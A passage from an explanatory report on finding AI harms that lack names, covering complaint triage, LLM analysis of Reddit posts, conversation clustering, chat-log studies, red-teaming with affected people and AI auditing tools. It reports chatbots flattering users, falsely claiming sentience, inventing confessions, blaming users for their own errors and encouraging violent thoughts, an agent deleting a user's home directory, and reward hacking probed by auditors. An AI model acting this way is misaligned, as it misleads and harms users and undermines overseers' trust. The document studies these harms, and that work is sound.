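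The Pennsylvania complaint, from two months later, also describes a confession, in which ChatGPT allegedly said it was programmed to put the brand before customers' well-being. In July, a North Carolina user claimed to have proof that the system had admitted everything. Reading these two alongside the February complaint, but not reading any one alone, raises the question of whether ChatGPT invents confessions when users accuse it and whether users then treat those confessions as evidence. Staff could test this in an afternoon by accusing the model of things it hasn't done.

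### The cost in false alarms

A rule this broad will send many ordinary messages to investigators. Suppose a company receives 10,000 vague messages a month, 100 of which concern an unnamed harm, and each investigation takes half an hour. In this invented example, the rule catches 80% of those 100 messages and flags 10% of the rest. A stricter version, which requires a yes to all of questions 2 to 4, catches 40% and flags 2% of the rest.

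| | At least two yes answers | Three yes answers |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine reports caught | 80 | 40 |
| Genuine reports missed | 20 | 60 |
| False alarms | 990 | 198 |
| False alarms per genuine report | About 12 | About 5 |
| Staff time | 535 hours | 119 hours |

The generous version requires more than three full-time staff, and about 93% of their investigations find nothing. Finding each of the 40 additional genuine reports takes more than ten hours of work. A manager could reasonably call that wasteful, particularly since investigators will sometimes have to ask people for private conversations that turn out to be irrelevant.

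But staff don't need to catch every report of a harm to discover it. If all 100 reports concern the same harm, the stricter version still catches 40, which is plenty. Now suppose a rare harm produces only three reports, staff need to see two to notice a pattern, and the rule catches or misses each report independently. The generous version has a 90% chance of catching at least two, and the stricter one has a 35% chance. A company could therefore use the stricter version for the kinds of complaint it already receives by the hundred and the generous one for everything else.

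## Searching public posts and chat logs for unnamed harms

Besides filing complaints, people describe bad experiences with AI in forum posts, app reviews and conversations with the chatbot itself. An investigator can search these accounts without waiting for a report, but nobody can read millions of them, so a language model has to do most of the reading. The results depend on the model's instructions and on what it is allowed to discard.

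### Building categories from the bottom up

Experts usually write a harm taxonomy first, then sort cases into it. Researchers can also start with people's descriptions of harm and group them until categories emerge. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) did this in *Move Fast and Mend Things* using Reddit, which has more than 100,000 active forums called subreddits. The Google-led team took posts from 1,000 subreddits, dated January 2025 to June 2026, and analyzed them in six steps with one of Google's language models.

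| Step | What the model did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Decided whether each post described a harm or serious worry caused by AI | 5.7 million posts cut to 575,000 |
| Summarise | Noted who was affected, how badly and by what, then wrote two or three sentences | A summary of each post |
| Extract concepts | Listed the problems in each summary in a few words | 1.6 million concepts |
| Merge | Combined concepts in batches of 200, removing duplicates and differences in wording | 43,000 concepts |
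| Build a hierarchy | Sorted the 20,000 most common concepts into two levels and defined each category | 12 categories, 47 subcategories |
| Assign | Read each full post again and gave it every label that clearly fitted | 21,629 posts left under "Other" |

One user, for example, posted that an AI agent had deleted their entire home directory while they were away from the computer. The model could reduce such a post to a phrase like "unauthorised file deletion", merge it with other phrases for the same thing, and group it under runaway agents. The analysis cost about $3,500, so a regulator or a charity could afford to repeat it.

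The team gave the model no existing taxonomy for building the hierarchy, but some expert vocabulary may still have got in. The questions that guided the summaries drew partly on earlier classifications of AI harm, including those of the AI Incident Database and the OECD, and the model extracted its concepts from the summaries rather than from what people had written.

### How accurate the labels are

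To check the filter, two researchers reviewed 50 posts that the model had accepted and 50 that it had rejected. Their judgments agreed well (kappa 0.78). The filter's precision, the share of accepted posts that concerned AI harm, was 0.70. Its recall, the share of harm posts that it accepted, was 0.97, because only one of the 50 rejected posts concerned AI harm.

Recall across the whole collection is probably lower. The sample contained equal numbers of accepted and rejected posts, but in the full collection the model rejected about nine posts for every one it accepted. If one in 50 of the roughly 5.1 million rejected posts concerned AI harm, the filter missed about 100,000. It correctly accepted about 400,000, so recall would be about 80%. That estimate depends on a single missed post in the sample, and would have been 57% with three.

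The final labels were harder to judge. Two researchers reviewed 60 posts with 129 labels and, after discussion, found 89.2% of the labels correct. Before the discussion, they had agreed on 71.7% of their judgments, with a kappa of 0.31. Kappa tends to be low when most labels are right, and a statistic less sensitive to this gave 0.65. Rowe and colleagues also attribute the low agreement to ambiguous posts and overlapping categories. The researchers were checking labels that the model had proposed, so their review could not show whether a post needed a category that didn't exist.

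### What the experts' lists lacked

Rowe and colleagues' taxonomy fully covered 13 of the MIT scheme's 24 types of risk, partly covered eight and missed three: the concentration of power, environmental damage, and the welfare and rights of AI systems. Reddit users did write about some of these subjects, but not often enough to produce a category. Anyone would struggle to trace damage on that scale to a particular product, and more than 70% of the posts concerned harm to the person writing.

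The team also lists four harms it found on Reddit but not in the MIT scheme: unfair treatment of gig workers by algorithms, the use of customers' data to train models without real consent, extra work when employers adopt AI too early, and grief over AI companions that companies withdraw. One delivery driver accepted an order at 2.45pm, was told to collect it by 2.43pm, and lost marks for lateness.

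Three of the four are finer divisions of something the MIT scheme already has. In the team's comparison, the gig-work subcategory matches two MIT headings, the training-data subcategory matches another, and vendor hype, where many of the workplace complaints ended up, partly matches a fourth. Only grief over companions has no counterpart. The extra detail is useful because a driver with an impossible deadline needs a different remedy from a patient whom an algorithm has misjudged.

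### Grief over withdrawn companions

The history of this harm begins with nearly the opposite complaint, about unwanted sexual advances from Replika, a companion chatbot launched in 2017. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi, 2025) found 800 such complaints in Replika's Google Play Store reviews. Some users had said no several times. One had chosen the "brother" setting to prevent flirting, but the chatbot flirted anyway. Others downvoted its advances to no effect, or received a blurred lingerie picture with an offer to unlock it for a fee.

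Such complaints had appeared since the app's release, though the press did not take much notice until early 2023. They peaked in December 2022 at just under 3% of that month's reviews, after the company enabled its chatbots to send erotic selfies. The reviewers already had words for what was happening, and the concept of sexual harassment only had to be extended to include a harasser that wasn't a person.

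In early 2023 the company removed erotic roleplay. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024) attributes this to outrage among users, while Namvarpour and colleagues point to press coverage and an order from Italy's data protection authority. Harassment complaints then fell sharply. But *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) describes an earlier case study of users who had valued that side of the relationship and experienced its removal as their companion's death. A company that counted only harassment complaints would have recorded the update as a success and missed the harm it caused these users.

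In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o, the model whose flattery had caused trouble that spring. After protests it brought GPT-4o back, then retired it from ChatGPT permanently in February 2026. Rowe and colleagues' grief subcategory contains 8,477 posts, about 1.5% of the total, and posts in it peaked highest in those two months. Smaller peaks followed changes at Character.AI, which restricted users under 18 in October 2025 and retired older models the next spring. More than half of the posts came from three subreddits.

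Some of the posts resembled those of bereaved people. One user wrote of a grief that "lives in a little corner of my heart". *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which appeared in the same month as GPT-5, quotes a Japanese user who had "cried all morning" over the loss of a friend. Others in the same subcategory wanted something more modest. One said that they didn't want an AI friend but missed the old model's tone, and resented being called delusional for it. A company can't tell how many people need help from a count that combines mourning with a preference for a certain style.

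Users also believed that the new models were "cold" and "soulless". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested this and reported that empathy was not what had changed. People can correctly sense a loss but misidentify what they lost. The same paper mentions a researcher who saw the attachment as the real danger, because a model that is good at winning affection may gain defenders who stop its maker from withdrawing it. "Grief" and "dependency" are both reasonable names for what users experienced, but the first suggests giving them notice and a way to save their conversations, while the second suggests that the company should have designed the product differently from the start.

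Under the earlier test for why a harm goes undescribed, institutions had failed to use a concept that the people affected already had. Users wrote of grief and of losing a companion, and researchers had studied such losses since at least 2023, but the official lists had no entry for them.

Rowe and colleagues' claim that the effects of product changes were visible in their data within days also needs qualifying. The posts did appear that quickly, but the team analysed them a year after the first peak, with an August 2026 version of the model, and built the subcategory from 18 months of posts that included both peaks. A fairer test would build the taxonomy using only posts from before September 2025 and check whether grief still gets its own subcategory.

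### What the filters drop

Suppose Maya, whose father's email assistant had hidden his failing memory, had posted her account on Reddit instead of filling in a form. She would probably have chosen a forum for carers. The study covered the 1,000 subreddits with the highest share of posts about AI harm, and a carers' forum is unlikely to be among them.

If it were, her account would narrowly meet the filter's 50-word minimum, because it has 59 words. Without the last sentence, it would have 47. The filter also excluded posts that did not explicitly refer to an AI tool, and only one of Maya's sentences mentions the chatbot. That sentence describes the story's main discovery, which the family made after eight months. If she had posted in July, she could have written only that her father's emails were lovely this year.

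Later, the merging step might put her case under overreliance on AI, the label that one reader of her form suggested and the other rejected. Even if the concept stayed separate, it would reach the hierarchy only if it were among the 20,000 most common of the 43,000 concepts. A harm that only one or two people have described would almost certainly not be, however serious it was.

The rules are sensible, since very short posts contain little for the model to analyze and a collection that included every complaint about "bots" would be mostly noise. But they are most likely to exclude people who can't explain what happened, who are likely to write only something like "it's not the same since the update, I can't stop crying". In the Replika study, Namvarpour and colleagues removed reviews of fewer than six tokens (words or parts of words) and, to save money, those of more than 68. Few texts would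 be both long enough for the Reddit study and short enough for the Replika one. Of the 800 complaints they kept, 317 were too vague for them to identify the kind of incident.

As a precaution, a person could read a few hundred of the discarded texts at each step, which would take little effort. They should also read a sample of the 21,629 posts under "Other", although many of these are probably errors that the filter let through.

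### Unnamed, or only unlisted?

The Reddit results mostly suggest that such a search finds only harms that articulate people describe well and experts haven't listed, rather than harms that people lack the concepts to describe. The companion users, the delivery drivers and the employees stuck with tools their managers had bought because of "buzzwords" all knew what was wrong. Reddit's users are also younger, better educated, and more likely to be male and American than most people, so they are a poor sample of those who struggle to be understood.

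In principle, a model that compares hundreds of thousands of posts could detect people telling the same story in different words, which is a sign of a missing concept. But the method's merging step turns 50 people's attempts at a description into one phrase, so the finished taxonomy gives the impression that everyone already had that phrase. Investigators could avoid this by keeping the original expressions attached to each merged concept and counting them. If 500 posts about one problem share three or four terms, the people affected probably have a name for it, but if the posts use 200 terms, they may need one. Outsiders can't run this test on the data that Rowe and colleagues plan to release, which for privacy reasons will contain summaries instead of the posts.

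The team also had to leave out comments because its copy of Reddit included only some of them. This is a serious loss when searching for unnamed harms, since replies are where people say that the same thing happened to them.

For *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT*, Noshin and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the main ChatGPT subreddit in the second half of 2025. They were studying sycophancy, a word that many users don't know, so they searched for 73 related terms. The terms came from academic papers, which limited the search to the vocabulary of experts. But when the researchers read the results, they found complaints that ChatGPT was blaming users for its own mistakes, which is close to the opposite of flattery. It told one person, "you misunderstood that", after giving false information, and it repeatedly sent another, who kept correcting it, links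 to a mental health crisis line. Noshin and Sultana say that researchers have hardly explored this problem. They found it only because their search was loose enough to return complaints they weren't looking for.

Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, collected 2,428 posts from two subreddits, AIDangers and ChatbotAddiction. They sorted the posts into 14 themes and found that trouble with self-control was the most common kind of difficulty. This is unsurprising, since one of the subreddits has "addiction" in its name. People join such a forum after they have settled on a concept, so it is more useful for learning about a named harm than for finding an unnamed one. The researchers also gave each post only one theme, so a post about compulsive use that ended with the loss of a companion would be counted under one or the other.

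### Clustering private conversations

Chatbot companies have a much larger source, the conversations themselves. Anthropic studies them with a system called Clio, recently renamed Anthropic Insights. A model first answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wants done, and leaves out private details (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024, *Clio*). Software converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then divides the answers into a set number of groups. Another model gives each group a title and a short description, and arranges the groups in a hierarchy that staff can explore. Processing 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

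Sharma and colleagues knew which distortions they were looking for when they classified conversations with Claude. Clio is meant to work without such knowledge and reveal what its designers call "unknown unknowns". It has had some success. In one group of conversations, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on a single topic. No individual conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but together they exposed a network of automated accounts producing spam.

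However, that was something users were doing to Anthropic, as were the other abuses the paper reports. Harm to users is harder to see if the system records only the task they requested. Allan Brooks's three weeks of delusion might well have appeared under help with mathematics. Staff would have to ask a different question, such as what the user says has changed in their life, and compare the answers for the same person over time. The published tests don't show how well that would work. Clio recovered the right topics for 94% of nearly 20,000 artificial conversations, but those topics had been written into the data beforehand.

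The other difficulty is that Clio discards any group with too few conversations or accounts. Anthropic explains that this protects privacy, because rare topics might point to individuals. Suppose the minimum is 50 conversations and a new harm occurs in one conversation in 10,000. A sample of 250,000 conversations would contain about 25 cases. Clio would delete them if the algorithm grouped them perfectly, and otherwise they would be scattered among larger groups with titles like "relationship advice", where nobody would see them. A sample of a million would contain about 100 cases, enough to meet the minimum if they were grouped together. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for identifying rare behaviour, and that failing to find a behaviour doesn't prove it is absent.

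Anthropic relaxes these limits when it uses Clio for safety investigations. It drops the minimum sizes and can link results to individual accounts, which a small number of authorised staff may then examine. Such a search could detect a harm while it was still rare, but it would be far more intrusive.

### What logs show that posts cannot

Chat logs include the chatbot's messages, whereas a person who posts about an experience chooses what to tell and may never have noticed the most important part. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) obtained 391,562 messages from 19 people who, by their own or their families' account, had suffered psychological harm from using chatbots. The researchers read samples of the logs, listed 28 behaviours to look for, and had a language model mark each occurrence. On 560 messages that they also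 coded by hand, agreement (kappa) between the model and the researchers was 0.57, close to the 0.61 among the researchers.

The chatbots showed signs of sycophancy in more than 80% of their messages and presented themselves as sentient in 21.2%. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. Conversations tended to go on for much longer after either side expressed romantic interest or friendship. Hardly anyone could reconstruct that pattern from memory, and a user in the middle of such a conversation would have little reason to complain.

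The study covered only 19 people and had no comparison group, so it can't show how common any of this is, or whether chatbots flatter contented users just as much. Moore and colleagues also excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions. Their senders had come forward because they felt harmed, so a search for unnamed harms should start with those excluded logs.

Logs have gaps too, since they contain nothing from a user's relatives or colleagues and little about what the user did after closing the window. They can therefore miss companion grief. The log of a withdrawn companion may end with a farewell. A company that looked only at logs would see that the account had gone quiet or moved to the new model, but it would miss the user's Reddit posts describing a bereavement.

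### Privacy

Reddit posts are public, but their writers did not agree to take part in research. Rowe and colleagues, Namvarpour and colleagues, and Noshin and Sultana all reworded the posts or reviews they quoted so that nobody could trace them through a search engine. Searching private conversations raises a more serious objection, because people tell chatbots things they would never post. One Reddit user had discussed intrusive thoughts with a chatbot, then deleted the history and the account, and was still "terrified I'll be flagged by the police". Searching for hidden distress could add to that fear, and could lead some users to stop confiding in a chatbot when they have no one else to talk to.

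Anthropic says its employees have no access to raw conversations when they use Clio to study general patterns. Outside experts disagree with the company about how well Clio protects users. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested artificial medical chats and found that layers of protection like Clio's can fail against someone determined to learn a particular user's secrets. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. It also commissioned an audit in which outside testers failed to identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the auditors assumed too weak an attacker, and they want mathematical limits on how much the published results can reveal about any one person.

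Formal privacy guarantees would make new harms harder to detect. They ensure that no single person's conversations noticeably change the result, so a harm that has so far affected only a few people would hardly change it either. With stronger guarantees, a company would probably notice new harms later.

Outsiders who study the data might at least ask different questions. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a trial in which three research groups designed their own studies of Claude conversations. The company ran the searches for them, on about 250,000 conversations each, and Anthropic staff reviewed every group of conversations by hand before passing on the results. This arrangement protects users, but the outsiders saw only what the company had cleared and could not go back to the conversations to check whether a group with a dull title contained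 something odd.

Donated logs avoid much of this conflict because donors decide what to share. Moore and colleagues received some of their logs through the Human Line Project, which removed identifying details first. Few people will donate, and those who do already suspect that something went wrong. Public posts could help investigators find donors. An investigator who noticed the first posts about GPT-4o in August 2025 could have asked the people writing them for their conversations from before and after the change. The investigator could then have compared these with conversations from users who had barely noticed the change.

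## Red-teaming with the people affected

Posts and chat logs contain harms that have already happened, while red-teaming can reveal a harm before a product reaches the public. Testers can also repeat an exchange until they know what causes the problem. But when they work from a fixed list of harms, the list determines which questions they ask and which answers they count as failures. Someone testing the email assistant that Maya's father used might have checked it for insults, leaked passwords and bad medical advice, and its warm birthday messages would have passed.

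### How testers choose what to look for

In *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who red-team generative AI or do closely related work. One was on a four-person team checking an AI system that writes comments under social media posts. The team divided up a list of keywords and discussed only those words. An outside expert testing a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. Few interviewees drew on research with users. When asked whom they were protecting, they gave vague answers, such as teenagers or "only consumers".

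Testing usually began after developers had built the product, when fixing a serious problem would be expensive. One tester's boss hinted that they should let the defending team win. An unnamed harm is especially easy to dismiss at that stage, because the tester can't point to a rule that the product breaks.

University researchers have more freedom, but they often borrow their lists. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of test prompts. Ten reused existing collections and generally adopted their definitions of harm along with the prompts. One chose mostly requests for illegal advice because he thought they were the most important and "most straightforward". Another was building a collection about social stigmas and kept those that looked reasonable to his team and to people living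 in the US. None of the 22 had worked on red-teaming with experts from outside computer science. One researcher collected real conversations first and then sorted them into six types of risk. This can catch harms that nobody expected, though it relies more on the researcher's judgment.

Both interview studies are small, and large AI companies may work differently, though their published policies don't suggest that they do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' published plans for managing catastrophic risks. Every company scored between 0 and 10% on processes for finding previously unknown kinds of risk. However, companies may do more than they promise, and these plans don't cover most everyday harms.

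Fixed lists let a team compare two models or notice that an old fault has returned. OpenAI might have stopped its sycophantic update in April 2025 if sycophancy had been on its list of required tests. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that risks aren't necessarily low just because a red team found none, and that the instructions testers receive can affect which risks they cover.

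In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how the wording of instructions affects red-teaming. They reviewed 228 exercises and methods, then had an AI attacker follow 45 versions of real instructions against five models. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% when they didn't. They succeeded less often when the instructions defined the harm (15.1%) than when they left it undefined (18.7%). But the examples and definitions came from five templates that also differed in other ways, and those differences may explain the gaps. A judge model counted an attack as successful when the target complied with a harmful request, so the experiment tests how wording affects the search for a harm that someone has already chosen. It can't show which wording would help people discover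 a new one.

### How Microsoft built DisaBench

Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026), in *DisaBench*, describe how a Microsoft team built a test for disability harms without starting from an existing list.

1. Red-teamers and disabled people tried several models and looked for answers that went wrong. The team also held five one-hour online workshops with more than 100 disabled people, whom it recruited through a network of disabled employees.
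2. In five working sessions, the team turned the problems into twelve categories.
3. Red-teamers and disability experts wrote 175 prompts. Each concerned one category, one area of disability and one part of life, such as work or healthcare. Of these, 81 were ordinary questions and 94 were adversarial, meaning that they tried to provoke a harmful answer.
4. The team put every prompt to three models, Llama 4 Maverick, Grok-3 and Phi-4, and collected 525 responses.
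5. Four annotators with experience of disability labelled the responses as harmful or safe, two to each response, without knowing which model had written it. A fifth person settled the disputes.

| Group | Categories, with number of prompts |
|---|---|
| Harmful advice | Physical harm (10), lost social or economic opportunities (16), pressure to hide a disability (23) |
| Representation | Dehumanisation (16), stereotyping and mocking (32), erasure (10), worse service (12), pity and glorification (11) |
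| Reinforcing behaviour | Neurodiversity and learning (10), mental health (12) |
| Denial of human rights | Denial of human rights (11) |
| Digital strain | Answers that overload the reader (12) |

The workshops produced tactics as well as categories. For example, participants had noticed that a model might reason in a discriminatory way when an employer asked the question but not when a disabled user did.

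The ordinary prompts produced harmful answers 13.9% of the time. One answer told a blind person to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg was done. Another gave a user who felt unsafe leaving the house a list of everything that could go wrong. The user had asked for that list, so a rater who knew nothing about agoraphobia might have marked the answer as helpful. Half of the relevant ordinary prompts about mental health led to answers that reinforced the problem, although the whole category contained only 12 prompts.

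Automatic filters missed nearly all of the responses that annotators had labelled harmful. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 1% of them, and a hate-speech classifier flagged 2%.

The rates don't measure how often disabled users encounter harm, because experts wrote the prompts to expose it and newer models have since replaced all three models tested. Microsoft staff designed the test, and Microsoft's Phi-4 had the lowest rate of harm, 16.0% compared with 32.0% for Llama, though hiding the models' names made favouritism in the labelling less likely. Checking whether disabled users get worse service requires an audit with paired questions, because an annotator who sees a single answer has nothing to compare it with.

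A model's answer to an ordinary question can also go wrong in only one language. One researcher whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed had asked a model whether using a phone for a long time would affect their eyesight. The English answer was that they would inevitably ruin their vision, with a sarcastic remark about going blind. The Chinese answer was not to worry and to use the phone as much as they liked.

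### Disagreement about pity

The two annotators agreed on 382 of the 525 responses, or 73%. Because they considered most responses safe, they would have agreed on about 61% by chance, and kappa averaged only 0.31. It was lowest for pity (0.09) and erasure (0.18), which means ignoring a disability that matters to the question. Agreement was highest for physical harm and stereotyping.

Eugenia Kim and colleagues argue that people in the disability community disagree about what counts as pity. They don't blame vague guidelines, because the same guidelines produced agreement on physical harm. This is plausible, but the agreement figure for pity is weak evidence because it comes from 33 responses. If two annotators each marked seven of the 33 as harmful, and both marked two of the same responses, kappa would be 0.09. If both marked four of the same responses, it would be 0.46.

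The annotators' ratings of the prompts provide better evidence. Each annotator gave the highest harm ratings to the categories closest to their own disability, a pattern that random error wouldn't produce.

A team could easily test the explanation by asking the annotators to label the same responses again a month later, without seeing their first answers. If they often contradict themselves, much of the disagreement is noise. If they repeat their own judgments and still differ from one another, they probably have different concepts of pity. The team should then ask for their reasons. One annotator may object to a chatbot that calls them inspiring for doing the shopping, while another objects only when the chatbot assumes that they are unhappy. Splitting the category might resolve that disagreement. If the annotators instead value sympathy differently, splitting the category won't help, and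 the team should report both views.

Forcing a single label on every response hides such differences. The fifth rater, who decided the final label for the 143 disputed responses, had experience of red-teaming but was the only rater without experience of disability. This rater judged 57 of those responses harmful and flagged fewer subtle harms than the annotators whose experience matched the category. Someone looking for harms that don't yet have a name should keep the split labels and read the disputed responses first.

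### The right to reject a category

A category stayed in DisaBench only if the harm appeared in models' answers and the disabled contributors recognised it as meaningful, no matter how easy the harm was to measure.

This veto prevents outsiders from deciding what ought to offend disabled people. Many English speakers find "handicapped" offensive, but French officials use the word, so a researcher might be wrong to count every use as harmful. The veto also limits the company's influence. Eugenia Kim and colleagues acknowledge that AI developers may prefer to define harms in ways they can easily address.

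The people affected may not recognise a real harm, though. If Anna, the student who believed that academia rewards merit, had sat on a panel about unfair funding decisions, she might have vetoed the category that described her own case. Requiring a harm to appear in models' answers could also exclude harms that nobody can see in any single answer, such as a skewed pattern of job adverts. The workshop participants came from an employee network, so people whose disabilities keep them out of work had less chance to contribute. They may have met problems that employees haven't, for instance when claiming benefits.

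A modified rule could keep most of the protection. The contributors would still decide what goes on the published list, but the team would keep rejected proposals in a separate file, with examples and the reasons for rejecting them. The team would note whether contributors said "this doesn't harm us", which is a good reason to drop a category, or "I don't see what you mean", which may be a sign that they lack the concept. A different group could review the file when new reports arrive.

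### What testing cost the targets of a stereotype

Many people in South Korea look down on graduates of universities outside Seoul, which they call by the derogatory term *jibangdae*. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked 20 students and graduates of these universities to make chatbots express the stereotype. After a 20-minute lesson, the participants had 45 minutes to attack a chatbot of their choice, usually ChatGPT. They could use prompt templates, which had examples on unrelated subjects to avoid steering them. They made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful, 16 unsuccessful and 14 ambiguous.

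One participant, a private tutor, had heard that parents in his area usually wanted tutors from prestigious universities. He asked ChatGPT to write a scene in which a parent interviews a tutor from a regional university and then disparages him to a friend. ChatGPT added that the tutor looked shabby and spoke without confidence, which the prompt hadn't mentioned.

When an answer made participants uneasy in a way they recognized from real discrimination, they asked more about it. They treated these feelings as early evidence, much as Jaggar recommended. Some of the problems they found would not appear on a list of insults. They noted 35 cases in which a chatbot assumed that regional universities or their students were inferior, and 27 in which it presented inequality as a fact of life. Some answers advised the user to overcome discrimination through personal effort.

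The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show that insiders find more than other testers would. The researchers had also told participants which stereotype to look for. Many attempts asked the chatbot to play a prejudiced person. Requested insults reveal little about what ordinary users encounter, so the prejudice that chatbots added without being asked is more informative.

The researchers measured participants' state of mind before and after the task. The last column gives the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes, so a value of 1 is a large effect.

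| Measure | Change | Size of change |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 |
| Negative emotions | Rose | 1.00 |
| Awareness of stigma | Rose | 0.71 |
| Esteem for one's group | Fell | 0.47 |
| Individual self-esteem | No clear change | – |
| Positive emotions | No clear change | – |

Five of the 20 participants reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend further support. One participant said that when the AI speaks, "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me". One man felt ashamed even though his attacks all failed, because he had used his own experiences to try to get ChatGPT to call him inferior. Most participants nonetheless said they would take part again, and 14 wanted more time. The study had no control group or later follow-up, so it is unclear how long the distress lasted or whether other offensive material would have caused as much.

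To protect participants, Sieun Kim and colleagues turned away seven applicants with possible symptoms of trauma, paid people in full even if they stopped early, and had staff trained in counselling watch for distress. Participants also had a meditation break, a debriefing and access to free counselling. The study didn't test which of these precautions helped. Screening removes some of the people who may know a harm best, but those people could still write an account of it or comment on a summary without provoking the chatbot.

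The researchers suggest treating good answers as achievements too, so that participants don't succeed only when a chatbot demeans them. DisaBench's annotators worked for at most 60 to 90 minutes at a time and could pass distressing categories to someone else. Software can also take over once a person has found a pattern, so that the person sees the insulting answer once instead of forty times. Commercial red teams protect their members less well, since most of the companies in Ren and colleagues' interviews offered no formal psychological support.

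### Whether AI auditors find unlisted harms

Software that can repeat a test might also be able to look for new harms by itself. However, *ANCHOR* (2026) describes Petri, a leading auditing tool, as a way to test hypotheses that researchers specify. In Petri, one AI model invents a scenario and improvises the user's part, a second responds as it would to a real user, and a third scores the conversation.

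*Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) found that the results can depend heavily on what the auditor knows. The researchers told Petri's auditor which behaviour to look for, such as reward hacking, in which a model uses an unintended workaround to complete an impossible coding task. With one pair of models, the average score for reward hacking rose from 1.7 to 6.1 on a ten-point scale when the auditor also received records of the target's earlier behaviour and the abstract of a paper on the subject. In a follow-up, the abstract alone produced most of the increase, so a short description of the problem helped the auditor more than records of what the model had done. The extra material had no consistent effect on scores for sycophancy.

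*AuditBench* (2026), which tests AI investigators on models with hidden behaviours, comes closer to an open search. It ran Petri three times on each of 106 ready-made scenarios. A judge model scored each conversation for how concerning it was and for bizarre behaviour the user had not prompted, and the investigator could read the 50 highest-scoring ones. These scores don't require a named harm, but the researchers knew which behaviours they were testing for, so a success would show that an AI can find something people can already describe. A harm that resembles good service, such as a warm, punctual email, would also rank low because it would not seem bizarre.

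None of these results shows an AI auditor discovering a harm that nobody had described. For a fairer test, researchers could audit a model known to have had a problem that people recognised only recently, such as ChatGPT's false claims to have passed on users' complaints. They would have to use an auditor trained before the problem became public, and give readers the transcripts without telling them what to look for.

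### Long conversations

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 researchers, 19 of whom tested only single prompts. Multi-turn tests are still short compared with the conversations that caused some of the worst harm.

| Test or case | Length |
|---|---|
| DisaBench | One prompt and one response |
| Study of regional university stereotypes | 6.7 turns per attack on average, 26 at most |
| AuditBench's Petri runs | Up to 15 turns |
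| Slater and colleagues | Up to 60 turns for the auditor, including planning |
| Allan Brooks and ChatGPT | More than a million words over about three weeks |

No volunteer should go through three weeks like Brooks's for a test. Researchers could instead give a model the first 150 messages of a donated conversation, record its next reply, and then ask the same final question in a new conversation. If the model encourages a delusion only after the long history, the history is probably affecting its answer. This method tests one reply at a time, because the donor would have written something else if the earlier replies had been different.

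An AI could play the user for hundreds of messages, which avoids that problem. But a simulated user doesn't lose sleep or stop seeing friends, so the researchers would have to decide beforehand which signs of harm to count. They might then find only harms they had already thought of. Asking real users to keep a brief diary for a month would be slower, but could reveal effects that nobody thought to simulate.

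### From a feeling to a repeatable test

The following untested plan combines these methods. It starts from a report in which someone describes a feeling but can't explain its cause.

1. Copy the person's words onto the session sheet without giving the problem a name.
2. Invite about six people in a similar situation and two who aren't. Explain the risks, pay them for the whole session and let them stop at any time.
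3. Have everyone use the product separately for 45 minutes, on ordinary tasks of their own. Whenever something feels wrong, they mark the place and note what came just before.
4. Compare the marks. Write down every explanation that participants suggest, including those that others reject.
5. Turn each explanation into a prediction about what the product will do if one detail changes.
6. Have software run both versions many times in new conversations. Raters who don't know the prediction count the results.
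7. Ask the participants whether the test captures what bothered them. If it does, run it before every update. If it doesn't, return to step 4.

Suppose a retired man called Idris tells his chatbot that his wife has died, and later reports that it now "goes careful" on him. The team invites six other bereaved people to a session. Nobody has to write about a death during it, and they can use older conversations instead. Four mark places where they had shown the chatbot their own work, such as a letter or a household budget. One participant thinks its tone is too gentle, and another suspects it has stopped pointing out mistakes.

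To test the second explanation, the team writes a budget that counts the same pension payment twice, and asks the chatbot to check it in 120 new conversations. The chatbot points out the error in 36 of the 40 conversations where the user mentions nothing personal, in 35 of the 40 where he says his wife is away travelling, and in only 24 of the 40 where he says she died in the spring. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as that between 36 and 24 in fewer than one in a hundred such tests. The similar results in the first two groups suggest that a personal detail alone doesn't distract the chatbot.

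When the team shows the participants these results, two say they would rather have a gentle answer than a correction. Idris disagrees, because his wife had always done the accounts and he needs someone to check his. The team records both opinions and adds the budget test to the tests it runs before each update. Nobody has proposed a category yet, so the team files the test under "goes careful".

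## Naming a new harm and adding it to the records

The team that tested Idris's chatbot filed its results under "goes careful", a label that means nothing to anyone else. If more people report something similar, staff will need a category that people outside the team can apply, and a way to change it if it proves wrong. They can develop both from a cluster of reports in five steps.

1. Write a provisional description of what people report and what the system did, leaving out causes and diagnoses. Here it might be "the chatbot points out fewer mistakes after a user mentions a death".
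2. Turn the description into a definition with limits. Staff write down what a report must contain and what doesn't count. A gentle answer that still corrects the mistake wouldn't count, and neither would a mistake that the chatbot misses for everyone.
3. Ask people who didn't write the definition to apply it separately to the same reports. The set should include borderline cases, because almost any definition produces agreement on the obvious ones.
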